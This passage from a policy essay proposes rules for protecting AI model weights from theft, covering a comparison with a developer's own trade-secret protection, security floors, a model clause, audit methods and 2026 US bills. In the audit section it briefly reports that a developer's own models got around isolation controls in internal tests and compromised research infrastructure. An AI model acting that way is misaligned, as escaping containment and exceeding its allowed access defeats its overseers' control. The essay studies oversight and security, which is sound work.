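Better technology may eventually make such contracts easier to enforce. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes the Weight Custody Manifest, a standard from the company OPAQUE that is meant to tie weights to approved machines. The standard's public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips, so a drafter shouldn't rely on it yet.

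A rule can also cover too much. Anthropic uses small models for narrow jobs such as spotting misuse, and guarding them as closely as its best model would waste effort. Research code and model designs deserve protection too, but they leak in different ways, so they belong in a separate clause.

### The floor

Confidentiality agreements usually require the recipient to protect information as carefully as it protects its own, and with at least reasonable care. "Reasonable care" is too vague a minimum for an industry with so few members. A minimum for model weights should state which attackers the developer has to stop.

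Even a floor at SL3 would constrain OpenAI and Anthropic, since the reviews that Faisal describes place both at or just below it. A floor at SL4 from the first day would put both in breach, and the regulator would have to shut down their best models or overlook the violation, either of which would weaken the rule's authority.

For dangerous models, the minimum security level could start at SL3 and rise to SL4 on a fixed date. Bearman suggests that companies identify the improvements they can make now, set a timeline and report on their progress. Anthropic already allows only approved software on staff devices, which is an SL4 measure, and its limits on outbound data would also be one if hardware enforced them. The date has to allow for the slowest items in the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, such as secure buildings and specialised chips.

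The floor also shouldn't apply to every model. Bearman warns that proposals that ignore the burden on companies and their staff will produce more inertia, and strict rules for harmless models would impose that burden without any benefit.

### Levelling down

In the worked example, levelling down reduced spending on the weights from $607 million to $448 million. To prevent this, the rule could forbid the developer from weakening the benchmark asset's protection, but the developer may have good reasons to do so, such as having published the secret or replaced night guards with better alarms. A ban only on cuts made "in order to avoid this duty" would allow for these reasons, but the developer's motive would be hard to prove.

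A simpler rule lets the developer weaken protection of the trade secrets used as the benchmark, but holds the weights to the old level for a fixed period, say three years. During that period, doing so saves nothing on the weights, so the developer goes back to spending on its trade secrets whatever their own value justifies.

The rule should define a company's previous level of security by which attackers it could stop. If the rule used a fixed list of controls instead, a company could let its security decline without breaking the rule, simply by keeping the same controls while attackers improve.

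This remedy may make companies hesitate to try new protections for their trade secrets, because they would have to match any improvement for their weights and couldn't reverse it for three years. A trial period of perhaps six months, before a new protection counts towards the benchmark, would help.

### The review date

Every part of the rule can go out of date, including the list of benchmark assets and the threshold for dangerous models. According to Bearman, the UK government has found that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks now double at least every four months. At that pace, they would double three times between annual reviews.

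Events should therefore also trigger reviews. Delaney and colleagues recommend a new risk report whenever a company starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Anthropic's February 2026 inventory, for example, listed no internal model more capable than Claude Opus 4.6, but an early version of Mythos Preview became available inside the company on 24 February. Even if the inventory was right when Anthropic wrote it, a yearly update schedule would have left the company's most dangerous model off it.

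The duty should continue until a review changes it, because a rule that expires unless someone renews it gives developers a reason to delay the review. The review should also be able to end the duty, since, as RAND points out, securing particular copies of a model has no value once the model is publicly available.

### The rule applied to four developers

For a laboratory whose weights are its main asset, the own-assets comparison never raises the protection of the best-guarded copy. It can still help if the benchmark assets include other weights. A laboratory might require two people to approve access to its commercial model but leave a late checkpoint on a research cluster that hundreds of staff can read. The rule would make it protect the checkpoint as strictly as the commercial model, but only the floor could require stronger protection than that.

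An own-assets rule is strictest for a conglomerate whose older secrets are better guarded than its model weights. Consider a phone maker whose signing keys control the software on a billion devices. Its security staff have spent years preparing for serious attackers, but its new AI division may have copied little of their work. The rule makes the company extend that protection to the weights, provided it covers the whole corporate group and not just the AI subsidiary. Requiring the same controls would not work, because the division can't run a chatbot from a key-storage device. The company could also avoid the rule by selling the division to owners with no older secrets, unless the rule keeps the previous level of protection in force for a time after the sale.

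An own-assets rule would be pointless for weights a developer has already published. It still applies before publication, and to versions the developer never intends to release, such as one fine-tuned on biological data to see how dangerous the public version could become. A more serious problem is that guarding a dangerous model costs money and publishing it ends the duty. If no other law restricts publication, the rule gives the developer a small reason to release the weights it was meant to protect. A drafter can't fix this within the security clause and needs a separate rule on which weights a developer may publish.

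The comparison requires little of a small firm with little to protect. A start-up that keeps its plans in a shared folder can keep its weights there too, which is harmless if the model is harmless. But a ten-person company could train a specialised model for designing pathogens, and then only the floor would require it to protect the weights well. Meeting SL3 might cost the company more than it earns. It could store the model with a host that already meets SL3, and if it can't afford that either, it probably shouldn't keep the weights. An exemption based on revenue would let the company keep them with weaker security, which would increase the risk to everyone the model could hurt.

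### A model clause

The following clause is the author's own illustration. No legislature or company has adopted it, and the figures in square brackets are placeholders.

> (1) The developer shall protect every copy of covered weights that it, or anyone acting for it, holds.
>
> (2) Against each route of attack, the protection shall:
>
> (a) resist theft at least as well as the strongest protection that the developer's corporate group gives any listed asset;
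>
> (b) reflect the care that a reasonable developer would take, counting harm to everyone; and
>
> (c) be able to stop organised criminal groups and insiders and, from [date], the standard operations of leading states.
>
> (3) If the protection in (2)(a) weakens, or the weights leave the group, whoever holds the weights shall maintain the earlier level of protection for [three] years.
>
> (4) The regulator shall review the listed assets, the covered weights and the level in (2)(c) every [year], and whenever the developer starts using a substantially more dangerous model. The duty continues until a review changes it.
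>
> "Covered weights" are the weights of any model whose theft, in the regulator's view, could contribute to a catastrophe. They include unfinished, altered and compressed versions, until an assessment shows that a version is safe to exclude. They do not include weights that the public can already obtain.
>
> "Listed assets" are software signing keys, customer data, unreleased financial results, unreleased product designs and the weights of other models, if staff use them regularly and no government prescribes their protection.
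>
> "Insiders" are people with authorised access to the weights or to the machines that hold them, whoever employs them.

| Phrase | Purpose |
|---|---|
| "anyone acting for it" | Covers cloud hosts and contractors |
| "each route of attack" | Stops strong network security from making up for weak vetting or unlocked doors |
| "all of the following" | Makes the strictest standard govern without anyone having to rank the three |
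| "resists theft" | Compares results, so the developer can use different controls for keys and weights |
| "strongest protection" | Prevents the developer from choosing an easy benchmark |
| "corporate group" | Reaches secrets that a parent or sister company holds |
| "counting harm to everyone" | Rules out the defence that a precaution cost the developer more than it saved the developer |
| "can stop organised criminal groups and insiders" | Sets a floor at about SL3 for developers with no useful benchmark |
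| "from [date], the standard operations of leading states" | Raises the floor to about SL4 after allowing time to build |
| "the earlier level continues to bind" | Removes the benefit of levelling down or selling the AI division |
| "whenever the developer starts using" | Brings in a dangerous internal model before its release |
| "continues until a review changes it" | Prevents the duty from lapsing through neglect |
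| "in the regulator's view" | Takes the decision about which models are dangerous away from the developer |
| "unfinished, altered and compressed versions" | Includes checkpoints, helpful-only models and smaller copies |
| "until an assessment shows" | Protects versions that nobody has tested yet |
| "weights that the public can already obtain" | Ends the duty where secrecy no longer helps |
| "if staff use them regularly" | Excludes sealed archives, whose protection no working model could match |
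| "no government prescribes their protection" | Keeps classified systems from becoming the benchmark for commercial ones |
| "whoever employs them" | Settles whether a cloud provider's technicians are insiders |

Paragraph (2)(b) is as vague as the FTC's order against LabMD, so a regulator would probably rely on (a) and (c) when ordering improvements and leave the courts to apply (b) after a theft.

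## Checking and enforcing the rule

A regulator can order improvements only after finding out how well a developer protects its weights and its benchmark assets. Companies publish very little about how they protect either, so most of the evidence has to come from inside the developer.

### What companies disclose

Wang and colleagues made the fullest outside attempt to check compliance with the 2023 White House commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 signatories on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers independently scored each company on each indicator. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest with their co-authors.

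Three of the indicators concern weight security: whether the company has security practices for its weights, runs an insider-threat programme, and limits access to staff who need it. The average score on these was 17%, the lowest for any of the eight commitments, compared with 53% overall. Eleven companies scored zero and none got full marks. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each earned two of the three points, and only Anthropic disclosed an insider-risk programme.

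The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but these scores average 17%. Three companies have two points each, and Amazon and Google have one each, for a total of eight points out of a possible 48. The higher average comes from a table that gives Palantir all three points, although the text lists Palantir among the companies with none. Palantir's overall score in the text, 11 out of 30, fits the lower average.

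These scores measure disclosure, not security. A zero means the researchers found no adequate document, so a company that guards its weights well but publishes nothing about it would score zero. The signatories had promised to report publicly on what their models can do, but not on how they protect them. Wang and colleagues also automatically gave full marks for watermarking to companies that make no images or audio, but did not similarly adjust the weight security scores of companies that train few models. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, earned all eight points awarded, 44% of the points available to them.

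Even full marks would not show that a company had kept its commitment. The White House text commits a company to an insider-threat programme consistent with the protection of its most valuable trade secrets. Anthropic earned its point because its policy indicated that a programme existed, but this does not show how the programme compares with the company's protection of its trade secrets. Nobody outside the companies has tested the self-referential part of the commitment.

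Newer scorecards don't fill this gap. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using evidence up to June 2026. Anthropic got a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. None of the indicators is specifically about weight security, so these grades can't show whether the 17% average has improved. The December 2026 reviews of OpenAI and Anthropic did concern security, but Anthropic says the reviewers had no access to its internal systems.

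Wang and colleagues recommend that companies publish a report six months after making a commitment, explaining what they did about each part. Such reports would help, but each company would still be describing its own security. Checking an own-assets rule requires an outsider who can look at both the weights and the secrets.

### Auditing an own-assets rule

The auditor starts with an inventory of every copy of the weights and every asset that could serve as the benchmark. The developer can draft it, but the draft will omit anything the developer has forgotten. Storage bills, backup logs and a search for unusually large files can turn up old checkpoints and copies at cloud hosts. The auditor should date the inventory and keep it, so that the developer can't substitute a weaker benchmark after a theft.

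Ranking the assets by value is harder. Few secrets have a price, so the auditor has to look for indirect evidence, such as what managers told the board a leak would cost, how much insurance the company bought, and which secrets it has gone to court to defend. The auditor only needs to sort the assets into rough bands of value. If the rule refers to the company's "most valuable trade secrets", the ranking determines which asset sets the required level of protection. If the rule lists several classes of asset and takes the required level from the best protected, the ranking matters less, but it can still reveal a valuable asset that is missing from the list.

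The auditor then compares the controls on each asset, one attack route at a time. Written policies are weak evidence of what staff do, so the auditor should ask for records, such as the last 50 access requests for each asset and who approved them. The results for a hypothetical company might look like this.

| Route of attack | Best-protected listed asset | Weights | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen password | Signing keys: access takes a physical security key and a second person's approval | The same, except for an old checkpoint that a password alone opens | Shortfall: delete the checkpoint or move it |
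| Dishonest employee | Financial results: 40 people have access, and the security team reviews the logs weekly | 300 people have access, and the team reviews the logs every three months | Shortfall: cut access or prevent copying, and review the logs weekly |
| Bulk copying | Customer data: an alarm sounds if more than 500 gigabytes leave in a day | A hardware cap on outbound data makes a full copy take 18 days | Adequate, though the controls differ |
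| Cloud host's staff | Customer data: the contract lets the developer inspect the host | Same host, but the contract doesn't mention weights | Shortfall: amend the contract |
| Tampering with the machine | Signing keys: a tamper-resistant device never reveals them | Locked servers, but someone with the right equipment could read the chips' memory | Exception: no equivalent device is on sale |

The auditor has to judge how well the controls work, not just match them one to one. A thief who stayed just below the alarm threshold could take two terabytes of customer data in about four days. Under the cap, stealing the weights the same way would take 18 days, so the weights are at least as safe from this kind of theft. Instead of cutting access from 300 people to 40, the company could also let all 300 run experiments through software that stops them from copying the weights.

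Controls that look sound in a table can still fail. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that, during internal cybersecurity tests, the company's own models got around controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of its research infrastructure. The auditor should therefore hire testers to attack both assets with the same skills, budget and time. The testers can try to steal a dummy file the same size as the weights, so that the real weights never leave the company's systems. Because a team learns about those systems from its first target, two teams should attack the assets in opposite orders.

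A few tests can't show which of two assets is better protected when the difference is small. In the earlier worked example, a thief had a 15.8% chance of stealing the weights and a 7.1% chance of stealing the trade secrets. Testers would need about 200 independent attempts on each asset to have a four-in-five chance of detecting that difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, and no company could put up with 400 full-scale break-in attempts. Ten failed attempts in a row are also weak evidence that an asset is secure, because that would happen about 5% of the time even if each attempt had a 26% chance of success.

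Testers can learn more by repeating the separate steps of a theft, such as obtaining a password, getting past the approval software and moving a large file out. They can try each step dozens of times at low cost, and the auditor can compare how often each succeeds for the two assets. A complete theft is also more informative than a failed attempt. If a team with a criminal syndicate's resources steals the dummy weights, the developer does not meet a floor of SL3, however well it guards its keys.

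Last, the auditor records the exceptions, which are the shortfalls the developer can't fix at once. Each entry should state the reason, the temporary protection, the person responsible and the end date. For the tampering risk in the table, the temporary protection might be guards and cameras, and the developer might check the market for secure devices again in a year. Without an end date, a developer can keep a "temporary" exception for as long as it likes. The regulator, not the developer, should decide whether to accept an exception or treat it as a breach.

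### Checking the other standards

A practical advantage of an own-assets audit is that all the evidence is inside a single company. The auditor doesn't need to see competitors' secrets or estimate how much harm a theft would do. But the work is roughly double, since the auditor must also examine how the company protects signing keys or financial results that may have nothing to do with AI.

| Standard | Evidence an auditor needs | Main difficulty |
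|---|---|---|
| Own assets | Controls and test results for the weights and the benchmark assets | Running a fair test on two very different assets |
| Reasonable care, judged by custom | What competitors do | Competitors keep it secret |
| Reasonable care, counting all harm | The cost of each precaution and the harm it would prevent | Nobody has good figures for the harm |
| Fixed list of controls | Records showing that each control works as the list requires | The list may no longer stop anyone |
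| Fixed class of attackers | Attacks by testers as skilled as that class | Only states can imitate leading states |

A fixed list of controls is by far the easiest standard to check. A regulator that can question every developer can check reasonable care much better than a private auditor can, because it can compare developers' answers without showing any developer another's answers.

All of these audits need people who know how to do them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules and objected that the blueprint's most important requirements, including third-party audits, rely on methods that do not yet exist. This objection is weaker for weight security than for tests of a model's dangerous abilities, because auditors and hired hackers have examined ordinary companies' defences for decades. But they still lack an agreed way to decide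 whether a developer can stop a criminal syndicate.

### What a developer can publish

A developer can safely publish the class of attacker it claims to stop, the name of its auditor, the date of the audit and whether it passed. It can probably also publish how many exceptions are open and how old the oldest one is. A thief would learn little from this, but customers and competitors would see whether the company fixes its problems.

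The comparison should stay secret until the company has fixed the shortfalls. A spy who read the table above would know that a stolen password is enough to open an old checkpoint. The inventory is even more sensitive because it ranks the company's secrets by value and records where they are. An audit against a fixed level produces no such ranking. The company could keep the inventory on its own premises and let the regulator read it there.

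Companies can probably disclose more than most do now. Wang and colleagues note that at least one company met each of their three indicators on weight security, so the others could presumably publish similar information without giving much away. OpenAI and Microsoft, for example, both said they keep a secure research environment and control who can enter it.

### What made security rules work in other industries

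In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues at RAND studied seven US schemes that enforce security standards in high-risk industries, including nuclear, chemicals and health care. They also interviewed experts from government, AI companies and the security profession. The agencies and industry groups that set up the schemes believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate protection, so they used rewards and penalties to change each firm's security incentives.

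The effective schemes were run by someone with authority, money and expertise. They set clear security requirements, verified compliance through measures such as audits and mandatory reports, and could enforce the rules, for instance by fining a firm or withdrawing a benefit it had already received. Where any of these features was weak, fewer firms complied and more gaps in security appeared. Mitch and colleagues add that requirements should be proportionate to a firm's risk and capacity, and that regulators should consult the firms, because both make compliance more likely.

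By this account, the 2023 commitments set only vague requirements and gave nobody the job of running the scheme, checking the companies or penalising them. An own-assets rule would fail in much the same way without inspectors, however well it was worded.

For AI, Mitch and colleagues describe four options without recommending one for every case.

| Option | How it would work | Likely security | Burden on companies |
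|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Congress creates an institute that inspects high-risk developers and can suspend their operations | High | High |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers must pass an outside audit to sell to the government | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | A consortium certifies developers and lists them publicly | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | Companies choose their own practices, with shared intelligence and optional government testing | Low | Low |

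These ratings are the researchers' judgements about schemes that don't exist yet. The researchers think the choice should depend on how dangerous AI is and how far market incentives already deal with that danger. They write that strict, government-led standards may be justified if decision-makers expect frontier AI to become capable of catastrophic harm.

The government-enforced option fits weight security best, because it is the only one that reaches every high-risk developer. A developer that doesn't want federal contracts could ignore the authorisation scheme, and one that doesn't mind the bad publicity could skip certification. The option also includes attacks by government testers, which would help because private companies can't hire anyone to imitate a leading state.

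### The federal proposals of 2026

Congress had several proposals on frontier AI security by early December 2026 but had passed no law. The proposal with the most detail on protecting weights is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July. It would require a large developer to publish and follow a framework that covers, among other subjects, cybersecurity to protect "nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". A developer counts as large if, over three years, it has revenue above $50 million and spends at least $1 billion on AI development.

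This resembles SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act, but the bill goes further. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would set minimum requirements for the frameworks, including the part on weights. The bill doesn't settle whether these would specify real protections or only what the developer has to describe. An outside auditor would check every year whether the developer had followed its framework. The auditor would see unredacted records, though the developer could insist on review at its own offices and restrict note-taking. The public would get a summary and a redacted report.

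The bill would also require a developer to report any theft of weights within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it happened, even if no one has been harmed. The two state laws require a report only after certain kinds of harm. Over time, reports under the bill could give courts and regulators a record of failed defences, which they now lack.

The largest developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need a licensed evaluator. At least every six months, the evaluator would judge whether their safeguards were adequate, including for models they use only internally. Under the bill, safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. That test is too weak to prevent underinvestment, because it compares totals. In the worked example, a developer under no rule leaves society with about $15.8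 billion of expected harm. If its model brings $50 billion of benefits, the developer passes, even though spending another $1.9 billion on security would prevent about $13.6 billion of that harm. A better test would compare the harm each further precaution prevents with its cost.

Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and with the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican. All three would put a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Hashim and colleagues call the revised FRONTIER Act the least prescriptive of the three because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

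The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the evaluations. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models before internal use and again before release, and models would have to meet government safety standards. The features that Hashim and colleagues describe concern testing and deployment more than the storage of weights. The timing of these checks still matters for theft, because a thief can take a model while the company is using it internally. A check before release may come months too late, but a check before internal use could require adequate security from the start.

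The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Developers may not be liable under this rule when a thief uses a stolen model for an attack, since the thief intends the result. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, though the commerce secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model.

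Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework would scale security to the consequences of a compromise. That is more explicit than a duty to publish a plan, but the developer would still be the first to judge how much security is enough.

A separate, more modest House bill would have the Government Accountability Office, which investigates for Congress, audit the measures that protect model weights, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The audit could produce the first independent comparison of the companies, but the office cannot order a developer to change anything.

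| Proposal | Main requirement | Who checks | Who could enforce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Publish and follow a plan that covers weight security; report thefts | Outside auditors, plus licensed evaluators for the largest developers | US attorney general and participating state attorneys general |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Independent organisations | Commerce Department regulator |
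| SAFE AI Act | Meet government safety standards before internal use or release | Government evaluators inside companies | Commerce secretary |
| Anthropic's framework | Security scaled to the consequences of compromise | A government agency | A government agency |

Judging by their published descriptions, none of these proposals contains an own-assets rule. Their prospects are also uncertain. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month. On 29 September, leading AI executives instead signed a voluntary accord on frontier model safety with President Trump. Hashim and colleagues add that the SI Force, a White House body, has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. If those auditors examine weight security, they could start on the inventories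 without waiting for a law.

### Whether the fines are large enough

A developer may find it cheaper to pay a fine than to comply. In the worked example, an own-assets rule makes the developer spend another $391 million on protecting its weights. This reduces its own expected losses by $175 million, so compliance costs it about $216 million overall. A single fine of $1 million, the most California can impose for one violation, would hardly affect its decision.

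The FRONTIER Act's July text also sets the maximum at $1 million per violation, but counts each day as a new violation, so the fine for a year-long breach could reach $365 million. If the same penalty backed an own-assets rule, a developer that breached it for a year could expect to lose money by doing so if its chance of paying the full amount were above about 59%. The chance that an auditor finds the breach therefore matters as much as the size of the fine.

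The daily fine is too small to enforce a much stricter standard. Moving to the level of spending that is best for society would cost the developer about $1,650 million overall, which is more than four years of daily fines. The EU's maximum fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would exceed that amount for a company with turnover above roughly $55 billion. The FRONTIER Act would punish breaches of an emergency order more severely, with civil penalties of up to $10 million per violation per day and up to ten years in prison for wilful violations, according to a summary by PolicyRisk.

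Under the July text, the attorney general could seek fines and also ask a court to order compliance, and a developer that defied the order would face penalties for contempt. Suspending a company's operations is a stronger measure, but a regulator with no milder option would probably let many small breaches pass. It may hesitate, for example, to shut down a service with millions of users just because the company reviews its access logs too seldom. Mitch and colleagues therefore combine suspension with milder measures, such as a plan to correct the fault, graduated penalties and public disclosure.

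### Should the government protect the laboratories?

Enforcing the rule means treating weak security as the developer's fault. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the U.S. government must treat the security of frontier AI laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had already called for government action to better protect data centres and high-risk models from foreign threats.

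People don't normally expect a company to fight off a foreign intelligence service alone, any more than they expect it to provide its own air defences. The public gets much of the benefit of stopping such an attack, so it is reasonable for the public to pay part of the cost. Governments also have resources that a developer can't buy. Mitch and colleagues suggest that governments share threat intelligence and give developers more access to government vetting and penetration testing.

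*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a larger role for the government, modelled on how the United States handles nuclear materials and dangerous pathogens. Federal agencies would sort AI models into hazard levels and set the safeguards for each level within six months. Independent examiners would work inside the companies, much as Pentagon staff oversee production in weapons contractors' plants. The hazard levels would give AI developers the shared scale of harm they lack, like the one governments already use when they exchange classified documents. But with those safeguards in place, there is little reason to also compare how a company protects its weights with how it protects its trade secrets, except to catch a developer that could easily do better than the safeguards require.

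OpenAI accepts part of this argument. It says that governments should require frontier developers to secure the systems they control, and it would extend this duty to companies that host or use models. Developers would remain responsible for their own defences.

Government protection has drawbacks too. It gives officials more influence over private research, and clearance rules could exclude many of the foreign researchers the companies depend on. Governments also don't always keep their own secrets well, as the suspected Chinese breaches of several US agencies suggest.

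Public money could also replace the developer's own spending instead of adding to it. In the worked example, a developer under no rule spends $216 million on protecting its weights, because spending more would cost the developer more than it saved. If the government provided the first $200 million of that protection free, the developer would add only $16 million, and the chance of theft would stay at 15.8%.

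If the developer had to keep spending its own $216 million to receive the help, the total would rise to $416 million and the chance of theft would fall to 9.7%. The extra $200 million would reduce expected harm by about $6.1 billion. Services that the developer couldn't have bought, such as a check of job applicants against intelligence files or a test attack by a state's hackers, are less likely to displace its spending.
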